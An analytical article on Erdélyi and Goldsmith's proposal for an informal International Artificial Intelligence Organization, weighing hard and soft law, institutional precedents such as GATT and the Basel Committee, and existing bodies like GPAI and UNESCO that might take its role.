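# Erdélyi and Goldsmith's Proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization

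## Why the authors wanted an international body for AI

The International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO) is a proposed intergovernmental body that would coordinate how countries regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar at the University of Siegen in Germany, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, proposed it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in 2018. They asked governments to create the organization soon, before national policies grew apart, so that officials, companies and academics could use it to discuss AI policy and draw up international standards.

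### The setting in 2018

Governments at the time had done more to plan for AI than to regulate it. Canada, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had each launched a strategy, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe the common aim as developing and commercializing AI to stay competitive. Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that these strategies included 125 million dollars for research in Canada, 17.3 million pounds for robotics and AI in British universities, and a Chinese goal of leading the world by 2030.

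Many organizations outside government were involved in AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith list the Partnership on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand, a European programme called SPARC, and seven technology companies that together dominated AI. Courts had begun to rule on disputes involving AI, and the two thought some did so with no technical understanding.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a revised version of their paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith recalled "virtually no discussion" of institutional design, including which institution should write the rules, least of all between governments. New non-governmental groups were each working on their own priorities without coordination. Governments had given AI some attention. Experts from many states had met in Geneva about autonomous weapons, though Chidambaram noted that the meeting was inconclusive and that the group dealt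 only with disarmament. In March 2018 the innovation ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a statement on AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the statement in *Calls for Global Governance of AI Miss the Mark* (2018) because the ministers had concentrated on fostering AI's development and left regulation aside.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal for an international AI regulator was early but not the first. In December 2017 Chidambaram had proposed one under the United Nations, with much stronger powers. Every AI laboratory and company would have to register with it and disclose their members and research aims. A laboratory whose new method surpassed human intelligence would need the regulator's approval before announcing it, and a tax on businesses that use AI would raise revenue. Chidambaram argued that if one country holds back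 from autonomous weapons and a rival does not, the first must resume or lose its position. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had a more legal concern about what happens to rules, and to the people living under them, when each country writes its own.

### Kinds of organization and kinds of law

Erdélyi and Goldsmith define an intergovernmental organization as one that is founded on an agreement under international law, has at least three members (sometimes two), usually states, and has at least one organ with a will distinct from that of the members. A non-governmental organization, such as the International Chamber of Commerce, has no founding treaty, is governed by national law, and has members that are not states.

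Intergovernmental bodies also differ in formality. A formal body, such as the United Nations or the World Trade Organization (WTO), has a binding founding agreement, a defined membership and permanent institutions. Members of an informal body share an understanding of its purpose, but no legal text commits them to it, and the body has few permanent institutions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international forum of bank regulators, works this way, and so would the IAIO in its first years. Strictly speaking, a body with no founding treaty lacks the first of the three marks, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith leave this inconsistency unresolved.

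For law they borrow a definition from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international institutions, who measure legal rules along three dimensions:

- **Precision:** how exactly the rule specifies what the parties must do.
- **Obligation:** how far the rule legally binds them.
- **Delegation:** whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith prefer Abbott and Snidal's distinction between hard and soft law because it covers institutions as well as rules. Under this definition, hard law is binding, is precise (or can be made precise by a court or later regulation), and gives a third party authority to interpret and implement it. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these dimensions, so a treaty full of vague duties can count as soft even though it is binding. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, is a clear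 case of hard law. Shaffer (2010), in *Transnational Legal Process and State Change*, describes it as binding, relatively precise and subject to third-party dispute settlement. A voluntary guideline on testing AI systems would be soft law, however exact its wording. Other scholars distinguish hard from soft law only by whether it is binding, or by its effect on behaviour.

### The case for coordinating early

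Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that AI regulation has cross-border externalities, meaning that one country's rules affect people in other countries. When countries regulate such matters separately, their rules tend to conflict, which causes problems for anyone who has to obey more than one set. Those people come to see the problem as international and national law as the wrong tool for it, so they press for international rules. By then governments have policies of their own in place, which are "hard to rescind without political damage". Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore want coordination to accompany national policymaking from the start. In the 2020 revision, they add that governments will not fix this unprompted, because domestic policymakers have limited ability to control what their rules do abroad and limited will to try.

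For example, a firm might sell software in three countries to detect signs of cancer in chest scans. Country A approves one fixed version and forbids any change without a new approval. Country B requires the firm to retrain the software every year on scans from B's own patients. Country C requires an explanation of each result that a patient can follow, which the firm's most accurate model cannot supply. The firm therefore has to maintain three products. Hospitals in A go without the improvements that B's rule produces, and B's regulator has no duty to consider them. The firm and some of the hospitals ask for a common standard. But A has already built an approval office around its rule, B has local companies whose products fit only B's rule, and C's health minister has campaigned on the right to an explanation. If the standard follows any one country's rule, the other two governments must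 back down in public. The same compromise would have been much easier for the three governments if they had talked before legislating.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith give no real case of two countries' AI rules conflicting and no evidence for the political damage they warn of. The national strategies they cite were meant to promote AI and do not provide either. They rely instead on an analogy with the recent turmoil in financial markets, which caught regulators unprepared, and judge that the stakes with AI are higher. The lack of cases does not defeat their argument, because they wanted to act before such conflicts began, but it does mean they were guessing how much harm waiting would do.

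The Center for Data Innovation made the opposite guess. In April 2018 it argued that countries with leading research, skilled workers and AI-friendly policies would have far more influence over how the world uses AI than countries that rush to regulate it. It said that if the EU wanted consumers to get explanations of automated decisions, it would do better to fund research on explainable systems than to restrict those that are hard to explain. A government that believes this has little reason to negotiate rules early, since it expects to shape practice abroad through its own industry.

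### How international norms settle

The argument about timing rests on a theory of how law spreads between countries, which the sociologist Terence Halliday and the law professor Gregory Shaffer set out in a 2015 book. They use the term "transnational legal order" for the legal norms, organizations and actors that together shape how people understand and practise law across countries.

In this theory, international bodies issue norms, and national legislatures, agencies and courts adopt, adapt or resist them. The national response then influences the next round of international rule-making. The cycle repeats until a norm settles, meaning that people in different countries understand and apply it in much the same way. Shaffer gives the example of primary school fees, which the World Bank's lending policies pushed developing countries to charge. By 2000, 77 of the 79 countries in one Bank report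 had fees of some type. Critics attacked the policy as illegitimate, and it conflicted with the UN's human rights norms. By 2001 the Bank was quietly telling governments that it did not support the fees, and by 2006 it had a reputation as the leading advocate of more public spending on education.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith adopt three of the ways Halliday and Shaffer say this process can go wrong. First, parties may disagree about what the problem is, with each favouring the diagnosis that suits its interests. There was already such a dispute over AI in 2018, when the G7 ministers wanted more AI and more public trust in it, while Erdélyi and Goldsmith worried about bias, privacy and autonomous weapons. Second, parties who are powerful at home but had no seat in the international talks, or lost there, may block the result when their own country tries to carry it out. In the invented case, these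 would be country B's software companies. Third, negotiators who want everyone's signature tend to choose vague words or leave the hard questions open. If A, B and C agreed only that medical software must be "suitably explained", each could keep its old rule, and the talks would have to begin again.

After countries agree on an international norm, each still has to put it into practice. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, following Shaffer, expect this to go better when the norm is clear, deals effectively with the problem, and was adopted through a fair process by respected actors with similar interests. It also requires intermediaries, such as officials, academics or industry specialists, who know both the international talks and the domestic situation. They think the most important condition is that the norm fits the country's existing institutions, its culture and the reforms already under way.

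Some of the evidence comes from bankruptcy law. During the Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other lenders used their financial leverage to make Indonesia reform its bankruptcy law. Indonesia enacted the reforms, but Shaffer, citing a study by Halliday, reports that outcomes did not change in the way or to the degree that the IMF had expected. The model rules and legislative guides of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, had much more authority. National representatives had helped draft them and brought them home as partly their own work.

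The comparison favours the inclusive, non-binding standard-setting that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had in mind. But they go further than their source, Shaffer, when they write that coercion "irrevocably destroys" a norm's legitimacy. Shaffer cites the political scientist Ian Hurd's observation that many structures began in coercion and were later accepted as legitimate. Shaffer also thinks that precise, binding rules with a third party to interpret them send states a clearer signal. If so, soft standards start at a disadvantage that a good drafting process has to make up for.

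### From coordination to a new organization

The theory gives fair reasons to coordinate early and involve many parties, but weaker reasons to found an organization. A transnational legal order depends on whether its norms settle, and Shaffer (2016), in *Theorizing Transnational Legal Ordering of Private and Business Law*, states that there is "no requirement that a centralized transnational institution exist" for one to develop.

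One case he discusses is Hannah Buxbaum's study of derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on another asset. After the global financial crisis, states agreed on general principles for regulating these contracts but then diverged on the details, partly because each wanted to attract capital. Some order still emerged. National regulators examine each other's rules and accept compliance with foreign rules as sufficient when they find those rules equivalent to their own. They also share information, and a private trade association supplies the standard contract that the market uses worldwide.

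The three countries in the invented case could likewise avoid setting up a headquarters or secretariat if A accepted C's approval of the scan-reading software. But the derivatives case has limits as a model for AI in 2018. Mutual recognition leaves the differences between countries in place, and it did not prevent disputes. European governments and firms protested when an American regulator wrote derivatives rules that reached beyond American borders. Mutual recognition also requires regulators to have rules they can compare, and there were few such rules for AI if the complaints of a "legal vacuum" that Erdélyi and Goldsmith report were right.

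Coherence is a better argument for a single forum. When international regimes conflict, people who dislike one can appeal to another. In an example from Shaffer's 2010 article, South African activists used human rights and competition norms to resist drug companies' demands for patent protection, even though the TRIPS agreement is binding. A lead organization for AI might reduce such conflicts, or it might become another party to them if the other bodies carried on as before. Shaffer also notes that many attempts to build transnational legal orders fail or only partly succeed, so an organization could exist for years without its norms becoming settled anywhere.

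Erdélyi and Goldsmith observe that states and other actors set up a new organization when they face a problem no country can solve alone. This is often true, but it does not show that a new organization is needed. Their stronger reason, as they recalled in 2020, was that almost nobody was discussing the institutional question when they proposed a new body. That reason could stop applying, and once other organizations had taken up AI, Erdélyi and Goldsmith wrote that a new one was not necessarily the best option.

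## What the organization would be and how it would grow

In its first years, the IAIO would be a forum where governments discussed AI policy and drew up nonbinding standards. It would publish these, along with recommendations and guidelines, to help countries write their own rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted it to bring together people from government, industry and universities, because they thought officials could not regulate such a complex and unfamiliar field alone. If enough states supported it, the organization could later take a larger part in regulation.

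In the invented example of the firm that sells software for reading chest scans in countries A, B and C, the first stage would be a meeting held before any of the three had legislated. Their officials would meet with radiologists, legal scholars and the firm's engineers. They might agree on a guideline for approving software that keeps changing afterward. Each government would then decide whether to adopt it. If B ignored it and wrote its own retraining rule, the others could complain at the next meeting, but the IAIO would have no power to stop B.

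Erdélyi and Goldsmith say that experts in AI, law, politics and ethics should take part in the first talks about how the organization works and what it regulates. They also say the organization should hold regular, large consultations with officials, companies and academics, so that people accept it as a fair regulator. In the 2020 revision, they say that a neutral country should host it, to limit political conflict.

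### Six choices about formality

Erdélyi and Goldsmith base the design on six choices, which they take from the scholarship on hard and soft law and on informal organizations. Each choice has one option that goes with binding law and a formal body, and another that goes with soft law and an informal body.

| Choice | Expectation about AI | Favoured at the start | Favoured later |
|---|---|---|---|
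| Binding commitment or flexibility | States will want to cooperate and violations will be hard to detect, but nobody can foresee the problems and opinions will differ widely | Flexibility | Binding commitment, once states have found common ground |
| Delegated authority or state autonomy | States will have strong incentives to cheat and their policies will affect each other, but AI touches national security | State autonomy | Delegated authority, with oversight and enforcement |
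| Collective or close control of information | States are cautious about sharing information on such important technologies | Close control | Collective control, to check compliance with any treaty |
| Low long-term or low initial bargaining costs | Powerful states will disagree, yet the need for rules is urgent | Low initial costs | Low long-term costs, through standard procedures |
| Complex or minimal administration | The body must first settle its purpose, members and agenda | Minimal administration | Complex administration, to support binding rules |
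| Routine or crisis management | AI is new, complex and unpredictable | Management of uncertainty | Routine management, once members share ideas and methods |

Erdélyi and Goldsmith saw good reasons for binding rules. They thought most states would probably want to cooperate sincerely, because none could escape the changes AI would bring. Violations would be hard to detect, since weaker countries lacked the expertise to keep up with the technology, but states would face worse consequences for breaking a binding commitment. However, AI was too new for anyone to list the problems it would raise. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected heated debates about basic rights, ethics and threats to human existence, and thought states were unlikely to agree until they had time to learn about the issues.

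Erdélyi and Goldsmith conclude that an organization with binding powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better than a weak one. The case for it is clearest when they weigh delegating authority against preserving state autonomy. AI will change which countries are powerful, so each will be tempted to break the rules to get ahead, and each country's policy will affect people elsewhere. They don't propose starting with such an organization, because states would not yet agree to it. Autonomous weapons and some kinds of data mining bear on national security, where giving up sovereignty is especially hard for states.

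The first two answers are hard to combine. Voluntary standards can be enough for states that sincerely want to cooperate, but states with strong incentives to cheat will ignore them when that benefits them. Each description may fit some states, or the same state at different times, but the paper does not address which will matter more.

Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, an early draft of work that Erdélyi and Goldsmith rely on, describe three situations in which states can do without strong enforcement: when there is little opportunity to cheat, when a breach does no harm to other countries, or when states refuse to let an outsider inspect them in a sensitive area. As Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe it, AI fits only the last of these. Vabulas and Snidal also hold that informal bodies cannot monitor and punish effectively where enforcement is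 the main problem. The IAIO would therefore begin in a form that states might accept, but without the powers that Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought AI would need.

Later evidence supports their guess about what states will accept. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, found that 32 per cent of informal intergovernmental bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones. Informality lets governments cooperate on sensitive matters without legal duties, and often without a paper trail. This also fits the third choice, on information. However, Erdélyi and Goldsmith note that close control of information usually suits similar states, and they expect the IAIO's members to be very different. A government worried about secrecy would also have to speak in front of companies and academics.

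Soft law makes initial bargaining easier because negotiators can draft less cautiously and governments need not ratify the result. Erdélyi and Goldsmith value this because they want rules in place before unregulated uses of AI do harm. Vabulas and Snidal, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lipson, point out that an agreement without ratification also misses the public debate that could win it support at home and hold governments to account. Erdélyi and Goldsmith do not discuss this drawback.

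The last two choices add less to the case for a soft start. A small staff is enough while the members are still deciding what the organization is for, and soft law gives them time to develop shared ideas. Both points depend on AI being new and states not yet agreeing, which is also the main reason for flexibility and low initial costs. The six choices are therefore not independent arguments, and a change in one fact, such as a sudden agreement among the powerful states, would alter most of them at once.

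### What the precedents show

Erdélyi and Goldsmith give examples showing that an informal body may become a formal one, succeed while remaining informal, or work alongside a formal one. They do not predict that the IAIO will become formal.

Their example of hardening is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which became the WTO. Vabulas and Snidal also count GATT as informal, since it had no secretariat of its own, and think members strengthened it as they learned the benefits of cooperation and wanted more enforcement. But according to McRae (2021), in *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, GATT had binding core rules from the start, rather than voluntary guidelines. It took effect in January 1948 with 23 signatories, and a member that gave one country a trade advantage on a product had to give the same advantage to all the others. GATT was weaker as an institution. Governments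 had planned an International Trade Organization to house it, but the United States Senate never ratified the organization's charter, and GATT ran on an interim secretariat for almost 50 years.

Much of the hardening took place in dispute settlement. GATT members could adopt a dispute panel's report only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Under the WTO, a report stands unless members agree by consensus to reject it. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, this added delegation to trade law, which already had much of the obligation. The IAIO would need a larger change, because it would have to turn recommendations into duties before a third party could enforce them.

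GATT does support a modest start in another way. States never created the more ambitious trade organization, while the provisional agreement grew to 128 members. Its dispute process also developed in steps. According to McRae, the chair at first ruled on disputes, later a working party considered them, and eventually a panel of three heard both sides. The WTO adopted the panel process with some changes, so experience under a weak institution did help states build a stronger one.

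Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), through which central banks cooperate, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) as organizations that succeeded without becoming more formal. They say informality was the key to the BIS's success in its early years and during the Second World War. The BIS is a doubtful example, because the source they cite for it is *One hundred and thirty years of central bank cooperation*, in which Borio and Toniolo (2006) treat the BIS as a structured organization and ask whether having one made cooperation more effective.

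The Basel Committee is a better model for the IAIO's first stage. Under its *Charter*, the committee decides by consensus and its decisions have no legal force, but its members commit to apply its standards at home by a set date and to take part in reviews that check whether they have done so. If the IAIO worked this way, country B could still reject the guideline on scan-reading software, but it would have to explain itself to the other members. The Basel Committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors, which already have authority over banks in their own countries. An AI body in 2018 would have lacked this advantage because AI had no comparable group of national regulators.

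The third path follows the Australia Group, an informal arrangement meant to make export controls more effective against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Participants take on no legally binding obligations and rely on their own licensing laws, but all have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is binding. The group supports the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the formal body that implements the convention and investigates alleged chemical attacks. The two can divide the work because a treaty already sets the goal. In 2018 there was no general treaty on AI for an informal IAIO to work beside.

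Erdélyi and Goldsmith mention a similar partnership between the IMF and informal groups such as the G7. One drawback of that arrangement, described by Vabulas and Snidal, is that the powerful members can agree among themselves first and present the result to everyone else as settled. An IAIO that worked like this would lose the broad participation that was supposed to make countries accept its standards.

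These examples show that each path is possible, but not how often states take it. Vabulas and Snidal provide some evidence in their 2020 study, which traced 149 informal bodies founded since 1815. By 2017, 94 were still purely informal and 19 had disbanded without being replaced. Another 21 had gained a permanent secretariat, four had gained a treaty, and 11 had gained both, which made them fully formal. Becoming fully formal took more than 20 years on average.

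About 7 per cent had changed fully from informal to formal bodies. Many states prefer an informal body and never try to change it, so this figure doesn't measure how often such attempts fail. It may also rise, because the 94 bodies were only 19 years old on average. Still, it suggests that organizations that start informally usually last and stay informal. That would disappoint Erdélyi and Goldsmith, who thought strong oversight and enforcement would probably be "indispensable" in the long run. By 2020 they called the prospect of a formal AI agency with regulatory powers "rather remote".

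Size is also a difficulty, because a global forum for AI would need to be much larger than most informal bodies. The informal bodies in the study have 24 members on average, compared with 37 for formal ones, and only 4 per cent have more than 100. Vabulas and Snidal explain that bodies without a bureaucracy are worse at coordinating large numbers of members.

### What the design leaves open

The 2018 paper's general definition of an intergovernmental organization requires a founding treaty and an organ with a will distinct from its members'. An informal IAIO would have no such treaty and probably no such organ, so it would not meet that definition, even though it would fit the paper's description of informal bodies. Vabulas and Snidal avoid this mismatch by requiring a treaty only for formal bodies.

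Even with a better definition, it would be unclear who drafts the standards, invites the experts and reads the comments. Informal bodies often borrow staff from a formal organization or, like the G20, pass the chair from one member to another. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want minimal administration and frequent, large consultations, which are difficult to combine. The BCBS normally gives the public 90 days to comment on a draft standard, and it has a professional secretariat at the BIS to help. Even the neutral host proposed in 2020 would make the IAIO less informal if it meant a permanent headquarters.

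The role of industry and academia is also unclear. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want the organization to "unite" officials, companies and academics, although the members of an intergovernmental organization are usually states. This is not an outright contradiction, because Vabulas and Snidal allow firms and non-governmental organizations to be observers or even members of an informal body, as long as states remain the primary members. But a company that is a member might be able to block a standard that would hurt its business, whereas an observer can only give advice.

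Companies left out of the talks may fight the result in their own countries, as Halliday and Shaffer's theory predicts, and in 2018 companies had much of the technical knowledge. But a company that helps write the rules for its own products has a conflict of interest. The BCBS keeps banks out of its membership and consults them through public comment. Erdélyi and Goldsmith came closer to this approach in 2020. They said that an intergovernmental body must lead, so that governments are sufficiently involved, while other groups take part in all aspects of policy design, but they still did not say who would decide.

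Erdélyi and Goldsmith observe that soft law is the only kind of law that companies and other non-state actors can use directly, whereas states make treaties. Companies with a strong position in the informal IAIO would risk losing it if the organization moved to a treaty. Some might oppose the change for that reason, which could affect whether it ever happens.

States may also resist giving the IAIO more power. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) starts from the observation that states value informal organizations partly because their design limits how much authority members can delegate. A government that joined the IAIO for this reason would need a new reason to strengthen it. Vabulas and Snidal add that some governments use informal bodies to prevent the creation of formal ones, and that formalizing a body can remove the features that made it work. Starting the IAIO as an informal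 body could therefore delay the strong regulator it was meant to lead to.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith say the move to binding law should wait until states have enough expertise and political agreement, and until the organization's purpose, membership and agenda are clear. But they do not name an event or date that would prompt the move, or say how much agreement is enough or who would judge it. The founders could, for example, schedule a review after five years or promise treaty talks once a certain number of countries had adopted a standard. Either step would oblige members to consider binding law without forcing any state to sign a treaty.

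The paper also leaves voting, funding and exact membership to later work. The voting rule alone could decide whether powerful states join. One vote per state would let countries with little AI industry outvote the few that lead it, while a consensus rule like the Basel Committee's would give every member a veto.

Scope may matter most, because it could change how the six choices are made. Erdélyi and Goldsmith treat AI largely as a single field, and they expect states to refuse delegation mainly because of national security. Software for reading chest scans raises that problem much less than autonomous weapons do. If the IAIO left weapons out, its members might accept binding rules on medical software fairly early. Erdélyi and Goldsmith come close to this when they suggest that later treaties might cover only selected uses of AI. The whole organization would not have to become formal first,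 since Vabulas and Snidal note that members of an informal body can sign a separate treaty among themselves.

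## Whether an existing body could do the job

By May 2020, when Erdélyi and Goldsmith revised their paper, several international organizations had started work on AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith now saw "a rudimentary institutional structure" where there had been none, and they wanted governments to build on it. They thought founding another body would be "counterproductive" if an existing one could take the role they had planned for the IAIO, since their aim was to reduce competition and duplicated work.

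In *The case for a global AI framework*, an essay from about 2019, Erdélyi had already left open whether a new or an existing organization should take the lead, and had asked whether states should still be able to invoke sovereignty to justify national decisions that affect other countries. The joint papers are more cautious and treat sovereignty as a limit on what states will accept.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith made this change only partly in the 2020 paper. In the abstract they still call for "a new AI regulatory agency", while in the conclusion they accept either a new organization or a repurposed one. They published a further version in *Government Information Quarterly* in October 2022, and in its abstract they propose an international "governance framework" without mentioning a new agency. In that version they add agency problems to the difficulties of regulating AI. These problems arise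 when one party acts on behalf of another but has interests of its own, as a regulator acting for the public may. They also provide a simplified impact assessment of the options for institutional design.

In the 2020 revision, Erdélyi and Goldsmith add the argument that governments have to produce regulation together with companies, academics and civil society, because they lack the resources and expertise to do it alone. Many people, especially in business, think of regulation as rules that the state imposes on everyone else. Companies that see it this way become wary or hostile and miss the chance to argue for rules that suit them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith think the parties' interests overlap more than companies realize, because a firm that cuts corners on safety may destroy the public trust its own market depends on. This is less convincing for a single firm, which keeps all of its savings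 while the whole industry shares the loss of trust. Having seen enthusiasm fade in AI policy groups that lacked clear objectives, they recommend that governments explain how joint regulation works and approach other parties with a clear agenda.

### The four candidates

Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted an intergovernmental body to lead, so they ruled out the World Economic Forum, which the private sector runs. They also ruled out the European Commission and the Council of Europe because they are regional. The G7 and G20 had wider agendas and were more useful as flexible groups supporting formal organizations. These exclusions left four candidates.

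The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, set up its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought it suited the early stage well because it was an informal forum within a formal organization with a long record of setting standards, which could help it become more formal later. The OECD had also adopted its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, in 2019. But to lead global policymaking, the Observatory would have to represent the whole world, including countries outside the OECD.

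The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of a 2018 proposal by France and Canada for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) report that the proposal failed at the G7 in 2019 after the United States vetoed it, and that negotiations then moved to the OECD. Erdélyi and Goldsmith liked the plan to draw on experts from many fields and to work with other AI bodies. But in May 2020 the partnership's structure, mandate and political support were unclear.

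Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the partnership the next month, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The United States was one of them, so its veto had not ruled out every body of this kind. But the uncertainties Erdélyi and Goldsmith had noticed became problems. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) describes how the partnership struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work and kept the GPAI name. In its merger proposal, the OECD (2024) promised lower costs, less duplication and an equal footing for all members.

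Of the four candidates, this merged body comes closest to the IAIO's first stage. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a council of ministers and senior stakeholders, and a plenary that meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy documents and decide on new members. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups attend the plenary as non-voting observers, and the OECD's secretariat supports the work. GPAI's structure therefore settles who does the staff work and whether companies can block a standard, both of which the IAIO's design left open.

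GPAI's work is also much like what Erdélyi and Goldsmith had in mind. After a council meeting in February 2026, GPAI (2026) listed projects that included tracking national policies, a toolkit for governments writing AI policy, and a voluntary scheme for AI developers to report how they follow a code of conduct. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of analyses of those reports. In the invented example of software that reads chest scans, country B could use the OECD's policy database to look up the rules in A and C before writing its own, but it could also ignore them.

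GPAI still has a membership problem, though a smaller one than in 2020. By the OECD's count, it has had 46 member countries since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and only eight of them are outside the OECD. Senegal is the only African member, and neither China nor Russia belongs. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's AI Principles, show that it promotes AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and pay 20,000 euros a year. Any existing member can still block it, because admission requires consensus. These conditions make it easier for members to agree on standards, but make it unlikely that GPAI will ever represent everyone.

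UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, already had a global membership. In November 2019 its general conference approved a two-year project to draft global standards on AI ethics. Ethics is a narrower subject than AI policy, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith noted that UNESCO has a broad mandate and thought it could extend the work. They expected the scope of any extension to depend on politics.

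UNESCO's members adopted the resulting recommendation in 2021, and the agency's later work on AI has focused on ethics and education. In September 2026, ministers from 25 member countries signed a declaration on AI in education that aims to protect children's development and teachers' rights, according to Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026). The next week, more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). UNESCO can still bring governments together. But according to a France 24 report listed by Newsroom America, the United States is withdrawing from the agency, which would leave UNESCO without the home country of several leading AI companies.

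The Global Governance of AI Roundtable met in Dubai in 2018 and 2019 as part of the United Arab Emirates' (UAE) annual World Government Summit. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought a forum outside the Western countries that usually lead such talks might attract governments that had been unable to agree elsewhere. It was also new, so it had no established habits or rules to undo. But its primary objective was to help the UAE's AI minister develop a national strategy, which was an awkward start for a neutral international body. Its future also depended on whether other governments took an interest.

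The Roundtable has not become an intergovernmental agency. Similar discussions continued at the Summit, and the UAE government's *Towards a Responsible Future of AI* (2025) records the proceedings of a later round table there. In February 2026 the World Governments Summit (2026) publicized a session in which the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba and an American investor discussed the direction of AI, moderated by the UAE's AI minister. Such sessions can spread ideas, but governments do not negotiate standards in them.

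By 2026, GPAI had a working forum with limited membership, while UNESCO had broad membership but a narrower subject. Whether this division of labour is a problem depends on how much AI needs a central body.

### Lessons from older institutions

Cihon, Maas and Kemp took up this question at the 2020 edition of the conference where Erdélyi and Goldsmith had presented the IAIO, and they cite the IAIO as an example of a centralized proposal. They define centralization as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade, for example, is highly centralized under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

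They take arguments from research on overlapping international institutions, illustrate them with historical cases, and draw six considerations about centralization. They discuss centralization in the abstract and do not assess the IAIO's design. Because they chose the cases to illustrate particular points, the cases show what can happen to a central body but not how often it happens.

One argument for a central body is its political power. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Where no institution is in charge, policies can contradict each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for ozone-depleting chemicals, even though they are powerful greenhouse gases. An informal IAIO would gain little of the WTO's influence, because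 negotiators fear the WTO's rules for being binding and enforceable.

Efficiency and participation also favour centralization. When many bodies deal with the same subject, governments and civil society groups pay for travel and reporting several times over, which is hardest on the poorest. Each body working on AI must also hire its own scarce experts. An informal organization could provide this benefit just as well as a formal one, but it would add to these costs unless other bodies reduced their own AI work.

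Slowness and brittleness count against a central body. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, begun in 1986, took 91 months to produce a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. It also had a much larger agenda, including the creation of the WTO, so the number of parties does not explain all of the extra time. Still, AI could change a great deal during a negotiation that long.

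Starting informally, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose, is a good way to avoid delay at first, because governments need not ratify guidelines, but it only postpones the difficulty of negotiating a treaty. If the IAIO had a hundred members by the time it first tried, it would face a problem like the Uruguay Round's.

Brittleness means that an institution cannot adapt or falls under the influence of those it should control. The International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. The IAIO's informal start would help it adapt, since members can rewrite a guideline more easily than a treaty, but it would not protect against corporate influence. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, and the IAIO would invite companies into the discussions from the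 beginning. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that many small forums are no sure protection either, because only powerful actors can afford to send people to all of them.

Choosing between wide membership and strict rules is a problem for all international agreements, but a bigger one for a central body that is supposed to have both. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The IAIO would likewise start with wide membership, in the hope that stricter rules would follow. Cihon and colleagues mention another approach, in which willing states sign separate treaties on narrow subjects, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons.

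**Forum shopping**, in which states or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them, can help or harm. Developed countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left a slow UN forum and obtained a ban elsewhere. A particular risk for an informal IAIO is that a government under pressure at home can move an issue to a powerless body and appear to be acting.

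On **policy coordination**, a single body makes conflicting mandates less likely, while several bodies can try different approaches and learn from each other. Separate institutions sometimes coordinate by themselves. GATT and many smaller trade agreements came together in the WTO, but that took decades.

Cihon and colleagues object that an ineffective central body may survive and block a better one. This objection is especially serious for the IAIO, because its informal start makes that outcome more likely. Members have little reason to close a body with few duties and low costs. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation and clauses under which an arrangement expires unless members renew it, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith's design has neither.

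The other objection is that the obstacle may be geopolitical. The IMF, the World Bank and the WTO are strong central institutions, but they had American support, and their strength may come more from that than from their structure. States with a technological lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have broadly opposed treaties on them. An informal body is less burdensome to join, which helps when a state is worried about the burden, but not when it thinks the forum will serve a rival or doesn't want the subject discussed there at all. The United States vetoed the International Panel even though the panel was meant to support and guide the use of AI and had no power to regulate it.

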